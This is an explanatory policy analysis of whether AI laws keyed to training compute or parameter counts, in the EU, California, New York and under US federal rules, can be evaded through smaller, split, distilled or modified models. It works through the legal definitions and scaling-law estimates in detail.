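# Can AI rules based on training compute or parameter counts be evaded with smaller, split or distilled models?

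## What the thresholds measure and what would count as evading them

Several artificial intelligence laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. Developers of models above a threshold have extra duties, which in the EU include testing the model for serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

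Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Critics argue that the proxy is loose, and that a developer could build a comparably capable model while staying under the threshold. Judging that argument requires knowing what the thresholds count.

### Parameters, training data and training compute

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. The parameter count is the usual measure of a model's size. During training, a computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers measure this text, called the training data, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

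One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these steps over the whole of training. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations per second. The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to how fast it goes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold in a week would therefore take more than 50,000 such chips at full speed, which chips rarely sustain in practice.

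For most language models there is a shortcut. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

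Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. A model trained on the same number of tokens would need fewer than about 107 billion parameters to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

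The shortcut suits "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. An error of that size matters for a model close to the threshold, but much less for one several times above or below it.

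Parameter count alone is a weaker guide because it leaves out how long a model was trained. The AI Act's recitals (the explanatory text that precedes its articles) treat a billion parameters as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines convert this to 10^23 FLOP of training compute, and two of their worked examples show how far the two measures can diverge. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The other has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on so much text that it took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A billion-parameter rule would cover only the first model, while a 10^23 FLOP rule would cover only the second. A developer could therefore evade a parameter rule by training a smaller model for longer, but a compute rule largely prevents this.

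### Why lawmakers chose this measure

The Commission considered regulating capability directly by listing the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to perform, but judged this infeasible because such models have so many uses. Training compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly accurately.

Developers also know roughly how much computation a large training run will take before there is a model to test, so duties can begin before the model reaches the public. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties such as cloud providers could verify the figure without seeing a company's secrets. They also cite scaling laws, which are fitted formulas in which a model's prediction error falls as training grows.

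Training compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares universities, small firms and individual researchers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, paired its 10^26 threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. The state's current law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. A State Assembly committee added the revenue test to the bill, initially set at $100 million, and said it did so to avoid over-burdening smaller startups.

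Heim and Koessler support using training compute as a measure, but they call it an imperfect proxy for danger and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) largely agrees and advises against using training compute alone. How much evasion matters depends partly on this role, because a filter can miss some models and still be useful if those models are mostly harmless.

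### Routes under a line

A developer could reach a total below the threshold in several ways, and the later evidence concerns four of them.

The simplest way to stay under a threshold is to train a smaller model, or train on less data, and make up for the loss with better data or methods. A developer could also train several models, each mainly for one field, instead of one large general model. Ten models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but none would cross the EU's threshold if regulators assessed each one separately.

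Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. These outputs may be ordinary text, such as worked answers to questions, or the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it chooses. The student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities without repeating the teacher's training. For example, a hypothetical student with 8 billion parameters could be trained on a trillion tokens of text generated by Llama 3.1 405B. By the rule above, training the student would take about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text would take roughly 8 × 10^23 more, since running a model needs only the two operations per parameter that go into prediction. The total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, although the teacher is far above it. This calculation does not show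 how good the student would be.

The last route moves computation from training to use. A model that generates long chains of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one, uses more computation per answer and can give better answers without further training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than is economical when running a model can usually replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute, within limits. The developer must then supply the extra computation for every answer.

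Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on selected data, and model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to an existing model and continues to train it. Both build on earlier computation, so whether they help a developer stay under a threshold depends on whether the law counts that computation.

Researchers disagree about how much all this weakens the rules. Heim and Koessler consider training compute fairly hard to circumvent because, with a given architecture and training method, less compute generally means a less capable and therefore less risky model. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and expects fixed thresholds to fail. The two positions are partly compatible, because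 Heim and Koessler assume a fixed method, while most of the routes above change it.

### Evasion, design choice and ageing

A capable model below the threshold is not in itself evidence that anyone evaded anything. Three different things can put it there.

Evasion means designing or reporting a model so that it stays under a threshold, in order to escape the duties that apply above it. A developer would be evading the EU's rules if it cut a planned training run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 9.5 × 10^24 solely to avoid their requirements. Leaving some of the training compute out of the reported total would also be evasion, and more clearly unlawful. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warns that the EU's threshold encourages providers to fit their models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

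A lawful design choice can produce the same model. A company that expects hundreds of millions of users may choose 40 billion parameters over 400 billion to save money. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter, so halving the parameter count roughly halves the cost of running the model. Training the smaller model on 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold, but the company might have made the same choice without the AI Act.

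Threshold ageing is the loss of coverage as better methods reach a given capability with less compute, whether or not anyone intends to evade the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe these efficiency gains as a gradual progression of techniques, distinct from active circumvention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about two and a half years later.

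On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects would bring more Claude models under regulation. A company trying to escape the rules would be unlikely to ask for that, so the ageing of the threshold seems a more likely explanation than evasion, though ordinary design choices may also have contributed.

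Building a model counts as evasion rather than a design choice if the developer would have built a different one without the threshold. Outsiders can rarely tell, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons and their motives may be mixed. Erben and colleagues point out that any compute threshold puts some pressure on developers to favour compute-efficient methods, so a rule may tip a decision that a company was already inclined to make. The distinction still matters for policy because penalties can deter developers from hiding computation but cannot fix an outdated threshold.

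Ageing is also different from the complaint that a threshold catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, called the EU's threshold outdated partly because tens of models were about to cross it. A fixed threshold can catch more models as developers spend more on training, even while better methods let more capable models stay below it.

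### Three tests of significance

Three tests help show whether a theoretical way of evading a threshold is important. They apply to any model below the threshold, however it got there.

The capability test is whether models below the threshold match models above it. The models compared must be of about the same date, because a new model below the threshold that equals a two-year-old model above it may show only that the threshold is out of date. The comparison must also cover many kinds of task. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. They caution that such small models appear to lack the flexibility of larger ones across different fields.

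Evasion also has to pass the cost test, meaning that staying under the threshold must cost the developer less than complying. Complying means paying for testing, documentation, reporting and security, and may bring delay or loss of secrecy. Staying under brings higher running costs, the legal risk of being found out and possibly a weaker product. The duties are lighter than a ban. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that leaves companies to design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, an approach that has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. A developer may lose less by accepting such duties than by giving up much capability. Evasion becomes more attractive if distillation, or extra computation when the model is used, lets the developer keep the capability at little cost.

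The harm test is whether uncovered models can do the harm the rule is meant to prevent. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says a training threshold is effective only if models trainable below it remain non-dangerous. This test and the capability test can give different results. The EU's presumption concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as AI advances, but the knowledge and skill needed for a particular cyberattack or biological weapon do not rise with it. A model well behind the best of its year could still be good enough for such a purpose, while a model that equals its larger rivals at translation or customer service might add very little danger.

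## What current laws count, and what they leave out

The EU, California and New York all use training compute to decide which models to regulate, but they count it differently and give the result different legal weight. In the EU, 10^25 FLOP triggers a presumption about capability, and the European Commission can also regulate models below that threshold. In California and New York, 10^26 operations is part of the definition of a regulated model, so the laws don't cover a model below that figure, however capable it is.

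### The EU's presumption and the power to designate

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientific experts.

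Designation is the EU's main protection against a capable model that stays under the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the parameter count, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a small but very popular model could qualify for designation.

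However, designation is slower than the presumption. A provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. If the Commission designates a model, the provider's extra duties begin only when it learns of the decision, which may be well after release. A developer that stays below the threshold may therefore gain time even if the Commission eventually designates its model.

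The Commission interprets the law to mean that a model belongs in the category as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, even without designation. But the duty to notify depends on compute, and the guidelines leave the tools for measuring such capabilities to later legislation. Until those tools exist, the legal position of a very capable model trained with, say, 8 × 10^24 FLOP depends in practice on whether the Commission notices it.

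The provider of a model above the threshold can also contest the presumption by arguing, from benchmark results or forecasts, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities that create the risk.

Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP must still document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Staying under the threshold avoids only the additional duties for systemic-risk models.

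The Commission has considered changing the figure, which Article 51 allows it to do by delegated act, without a whole new law. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early that year listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities and ranked systemic-risk criteria lower. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to simplify its implementation. The Commission had proposed it mainly to delay and ease the duties on high-risk AI systems, which are in a different part of the Act.

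Enforcement is also new. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How the Commission counts training compute

How easily a developer can stay under 10^25 FLOP depends on which operations count. Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total is cumulative and includes compute used for pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines set a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Providers must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's life, so a developer cannot keep a model under the threshold by doing part of its training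 after release.

Providers' estimates of training compute may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, even if its provider reported honestly. This tolerance is reasonable for estimates made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact.

If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the computation used to generate that data, including samples it later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion parameters writes the 500 billion tokens that a student model trains on. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating them takes 10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept only one sample in ten to get those tokens, generation would take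 10^25 FLOP, and adding the student's own training would put it over the threshold.

The Commission's guidelines don't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because the Commission thinks developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public data. They also exclude testing, failed experiments in data generation, and research that helps only by teaching people better methods. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute to find a more efficient training method, then count only the final, smaller run. Counting such research would be hard, since the lessons from one experiment may improve many later models, but excluding it lets the threshold become outdated as methods improve.

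The most important exclusion for distillation is the compute used to train the teacher (the parent model), which providers need not count, whatever the teacher's size. The guidelines set no condition about who owns the teacher, so the exclusion covers another company's model as well as the developer's own. They give no reason for this exclusion. If a teacher was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student's provider counts the compute used to train the student and to generate any private data, but none of the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

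Two other passages complicate the exclusion for distillation. Under the first, a developer that builds a new model by combining the weights (parameters) of existing models, or starts training from existing weights, must count the compute that produced those weights. For instance, a developer might make a student by removing parameters from the teacher and training what remains on the teacher's outputs. Because the student would start from the teacher's weights, the teacher's training compute would apparently count despite the exclusion. This passage would not require counting it if the student started from random values and learned only from the teacher's outputs.

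The other passage concerns what counts as a single model. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student that is only a later stage of its teacher would share the teacher's systemic-risk status, but one with a large pre-training run of its own looks more like a new model. The guidelines do not settle which view applies when a company distils its own teacher, though they treat modifications by another company separately.

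Not all lawyers read the rules the same way. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advises that a distilled model must take account of the compute used to create the original. The guidelines' own annex, which is more reliable here, excludes the parent model's compute. However, the lifecycle passage gives DLA Piper's view some support when one company owns both models.

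The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. A court could read recital 111 more broadly than the Commission does. For example, if a company trained a large teacher model solely to produce a smaller student, the teacher's training would arguably be an activity meant to improve the student.

### The one-third rule for modified models

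Under a separate Commission test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification as an indication of such a change if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too.

For an original model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25. Few companies use nearly that much compute on a modification, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes qualifying cases as exceptional. If the modifying company does not know the original's compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24. A company could therefore become a provider through a modification that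 would not have counted if it had known or estimated the original's compute.

The one-third test can also leave a model without a responsible provider. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold, but the second company added less than a third of the original compute. The original company never reached the threshold, and the modifying company would not normally be a provider. The Commission could still find the change significant, because the one-third figure is only indicative.

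DLA Piper doubts that a third of the original compute is the right threshold. Its lawyers have seen fine-tuning materially change a model's capabilities with a small data set and far less compute than that. The Commission chose a relative figure so that the rule would treat large and small models equally, since training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. The figure is a sensible measure of how much a model has been modified, but not of how the modification affects risk.

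### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) regulates "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". It defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

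The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later added 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which would make it a frontier model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by dividing one model's training into stages.

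California's definition has no equivalent of the Commission's annex and does not mention synthetic data, distillation or the merging of weights. Because it only lists what the total must include, a court could decide that other computation counts too. A student model trained from scratch is most naturally read as a new model with its own total, since its developer has not modified an existing model. But the phrase "other material modifications" is broad enough to support the opposite argument.

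The definition of a "frontier developer" gives a clearer answer when a company distills a student model from another company's teacher model. A frontier developer must have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, and must itself have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to train a student would not meet the second condition, even if a court counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The same applies to a company that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and modify).

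The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a model far above 10^26 operations and have only these lighter duties.

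The California Legislature recognised in the law that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. For now, California encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models below the threshold.

### New York's distillation clause

New York included distilled models in its AI law, but removed them about three months after the governor signed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), usually called the RAISE Act, originally defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

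The Act defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". It defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published cloud prices. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, $5 million would pay for 2.5 million hours, or about 4.5 × 10^24 operations. On these assumptions, the clause set a compute limit for distilled models more than 20 times lower than the one for other models.

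It still had several gaps. It covered models distilled from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not models distilled from those in turn. It also set no test for "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could have argued that a noticeably weaker distilled model did not qualify. Because the cost calculation included only the final training run, spending on generating the training data might not have counted.

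The definition of a "large developer" further limited the clause's effect. The clause did not require the teacher and student models to have the same owner, so any company's student could be a frontier model. But the Act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that spent $8 million distilling a competitor's model would have had no such duties. In practice, the clause would mainly have affected smaller versions of models that large developers had trained themselves.

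Both houses passed the bill on June 12, 2025, but it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that took much of its text from California's law and kept several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, after legislators had agreed to pass the amendments in the new year, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

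The replacement text, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published on January 6, repealed the original article. It defines a frontier model as California does, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and has no distillation clause. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, or around March 19, so the distillation clause was in force for about eight days at most.

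Governor Hochul gave a general reason for the amendments in her signing message, objecting that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the message at more length, including a plan to have developers publish frameworks with standardised criteria. Neither the quoted passages nor the legislative findings at the start of the amendment mention distillation. The record shows that the distillation clause disappeared when New York adopted definitions that had never included one, but not why that clause in particular was dropped.

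The amendment also changed which companies have the heaviest duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced the compute-spending test for large developers with a $500 million revenue threshold, the same as California's. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The lower penalties weaken the financial incentive to comply, but also the incentive to evade the law, because a developer that stays under the threshold avoids a smaller potential penalty.

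New York's version still differs from California's in two ways that could affect evasion. Its definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert, which would make it harder for related companies to avoid the law by dividing one model's training among them. The New York version also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which DWT contrasts with California. The department might use that power to clarify how developers should count compute, but it is less clear whether the department could restore a category of model that the legislature removed.

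### Illinois and the federal government

Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require federal evaluation of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It too relies on a single compute threshold and has no separate one for distilled models.

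Federal action could also remove the state thresholds. Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets.

### Rules based on parameter counts

The best-known parameter rule was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least "tens of billions of parameters". The model also had to be trained on broad data, be usable in a wide range of contexts, and perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety.

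A model had to meet all these conditions, so one with 8 billion parameters would have been outside the definition however dangerous it was. The order gave no exact figure for "tens of billions" and did not explain how to count a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, such as 3 billion out of 30 billion. The order referred to the parameters a model "contains", which suggests the total, but running such a model takes an amount of computation closer to that of a much smaller one.

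In practice, the order's reporting duties depended on training compute rather than parameters. Until the government set more detailed technical conditions, they applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This lower threshold allowed for specialised models being dangerous at far less compute than general ones. The current EU, California and New York laws have no equivalent threshold.

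The AI Act uses parameters more loosely. Recital 98 gives a billion parameters as a guide to which models are general-purpose, but it also refers to training on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels). The Commission instead uses a figure of 10^23 FLOP and counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters, so a developer need not include computation used to generate synthetic data. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also include a model below the figure that is unusually general, or leave out one above it that performs only a narrow set of tasks.

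### Four invented models

The table below applies these rules to four invented models from companies with large revenues. The teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The student started from random weights and took 5 × 10^24 FLOP in its own final run. Generating its private training data took another 10^24 FLOP, with no samples thrown away. At the chip price assumed earlier, the teacher's final run would have cost about $225 million and the student's about $5.6 million. "Unclear" marks cases the legal text does not settle.

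| Invented model | EU AI Act | California, and New York as amended | New York as signed in December 2025 | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch with 9 × 10^24 FLOP | Below the presumption; the Commission could designate it | Not covered | Not covered | No reporting duty, unless trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Student of the developer's own teacher | Unclear: the count is only 6 × 10^24, but the student may be part of the teacher's lifecycle | Unclear: probably not a frontier model, as the definition does not mention distillation | Covered, if its capabilities are "similar or equivalent" to the teacher's | No reporting duty for the student |
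| Same student, another company's teacher | Below the presumption at 6 × 10^24; unclear whether the one-third rule applies | Not covered, because the company has not itself used 10^26 operations | A frontier model if similarly capable, but no duties until the company has spent over $100 million on such models | No reporting duty for the student |
| Twenty specialised models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, sold as one product | Unclear: each is below the presumption, but together they total 1.8 × 10^26 | Unclear: the product may or may not be one model | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably no reporting duty, because the order defined a model as a component of a system |

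A developer that distils its own teacher model remains a regulated company in California and New York, even if the student is not a regulated model. It must still publish a framework covering its frontier models and, if it releases the teacher, a transparency report for that model. But it may not have to report on the student, which could be the model that most customers use. If it keeps the teacher for internal use, it must still assess the risks from that use.

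The EU's one-third rule might not cover the student model if another company owns the teacher. The rule concerns modifications, and training a new model on another model's outputs does not obviously modify anything. If the Commission applied the rule anyway, the result could depend on whether the student's developer knew the teacher's training compute. The student's 5 × 10^24 FLOP is far less than a third of the teacher's compute, but more than the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used as the threshold when the teacher's compute is unknown. Companies usually keep training compute secret, so this could happen in practice.

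Whether the compute for the twenty specialised models is added together depends on how the developer built them. If it merged their weights into one model, the Commission's guidelines would count all the compute, and the total would be well above the EU's threshold. If it trained each model separately and used software to send each question to the right one, the guidelines would seem to treat them as twenty models inside one AI system. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the compute of separate models just because a company sells them together.

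The result would change again if the models shared a starting point. Suppose the developer trained one base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then used another 4 × 10^24 to train each of twenty versions of it. Each version alone would total 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But the Commission regards a provider's later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, so it could treat the versions as one model with a total of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than eight times the EU's threshold but below California's.

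California's law leaves unclear what counts as one model. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which might describe a whole product that routes questions among twenty models. If so, the twenty separately trained models would count as one model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, and their combined range might also make it a foundation model. Counted separately, each would be below the threshold, and the narrowest might not be foundation models.

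## What scaling laws predict about staying under a line

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, provide a first estimate of how much a developer has to give up to stay below a threshold.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, which gave the formula its name:

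L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and L is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. N is the number of parameters (P in the Commission's approximation) and D is the number of training tokens.

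E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as the model and the data grow, while A and B set their scale. Together, the two terms are called the reducible loss.

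The constants published in 2022 were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

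With these values, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21%, and doubling the data cuts B/D^β by 22%. Because these effects are similar, a developer with a fixed amount of compute does best by increasing parameters and data at about the same rate. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under various changes and confirmed its guidance.

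### A tenth of the compute

Suppose a developer planned to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, but cut the compute to 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, the number of parameters determines the number of tokens for a given amount of compute, and the loss formula gives the combination with the lowest loss. At 10^26 FLOP, the best model has about 1.02 trillion parameters and is trained on about 16.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds 0.0321 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.0306, so the reducible loss is 0.0627 and the total loss is 1.880.

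At 10^25 FLOP, the best model has 312 billion parameters and is trained on 5.3 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss is 0.0945, 51% higher than that of the best model at 10^26 FLOP, but its total loss is 1.912, only 1.7% higher. The table compares these two models with two smaller ones trained with the full 10^26 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
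|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10^26 | 1.02 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 0.0627 | 1.880 |
| A tenth of the compute | 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.0945 (+51%) | 1.912 (+1.7%) |
| A third of the parameters | 10^26 | 339 billion | 49 trillion | 0.0675 (+8%) | 1.885 (+0.3%) |
| A tenth of the parameters | 10^26 | 102 billion | 164 trillion | 0.0848 (+35%) | 1.902 (+1.2%) |

These figures are extrapolations. The 10^26 model has about 60 times as many parameters as the largest models in Hoffmann's experiments, and over 30 times as much training data. The constants are also uncertain, and the standard error of B is more than half its value. With the 2022 constants, the same cut in compute would raise the reducible loss by 43% and the total by 2.4%, so the broad result does not depend on which set is right. The form of the equation may matter more than the constants. *Skaling*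 (2026) proposes a newer formula and finds that the Chinchilla form usually makes larger errors than the new one when extrapolating from small models to larger ones.

### Fewer parameters and more data

A parameter threshold is easier to stay under than a compute threshold, because the developer can replace parameters with data at the same total compute. With a third of the parameters and three times the data, the reducible loss rises by only 8%. A parameter rule would treat the 339-billion-parameter model in the table almost the same as the one trained with a tenth of the compute, because they are nearly the same size, even though the 339-billion-parameter model's loss rises much less.

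If the developer can also spend more compute, it can make up the whole difference. By the formula, the model with a third of the parameters would match the original plan if it were trained on about 103 trillion tokens. That would take 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly twice the original compute. Below about 150 billion parameters, however, no amount of data would be enough, because the loss from the model's size alone would exceed the original model's total reducible loss.

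Developers can't make that trade under a compute threshold. The 10^25 model in the table already has the best split between parameters and data, so any other split would make it worse.

The supply of training data also limits how far a developer can shrink a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text suitable for training, and reports that leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion. The model with a third of the parameters would need about a sixth of that stock, and the one with a tenth would need more than half. Developers can also repeat data or generate it with other models, but neither is certain to be as useful as new text.

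The data limit matters less for smaller models. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a model with a third of the usual parameters would have 104 billion and need 16 trillion tokens, about as many as leading models were already being trained on when Caputo wrote. The Commission's example of a 600-million-parameter model used far more data for its size. Its reported compute implies about 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter.

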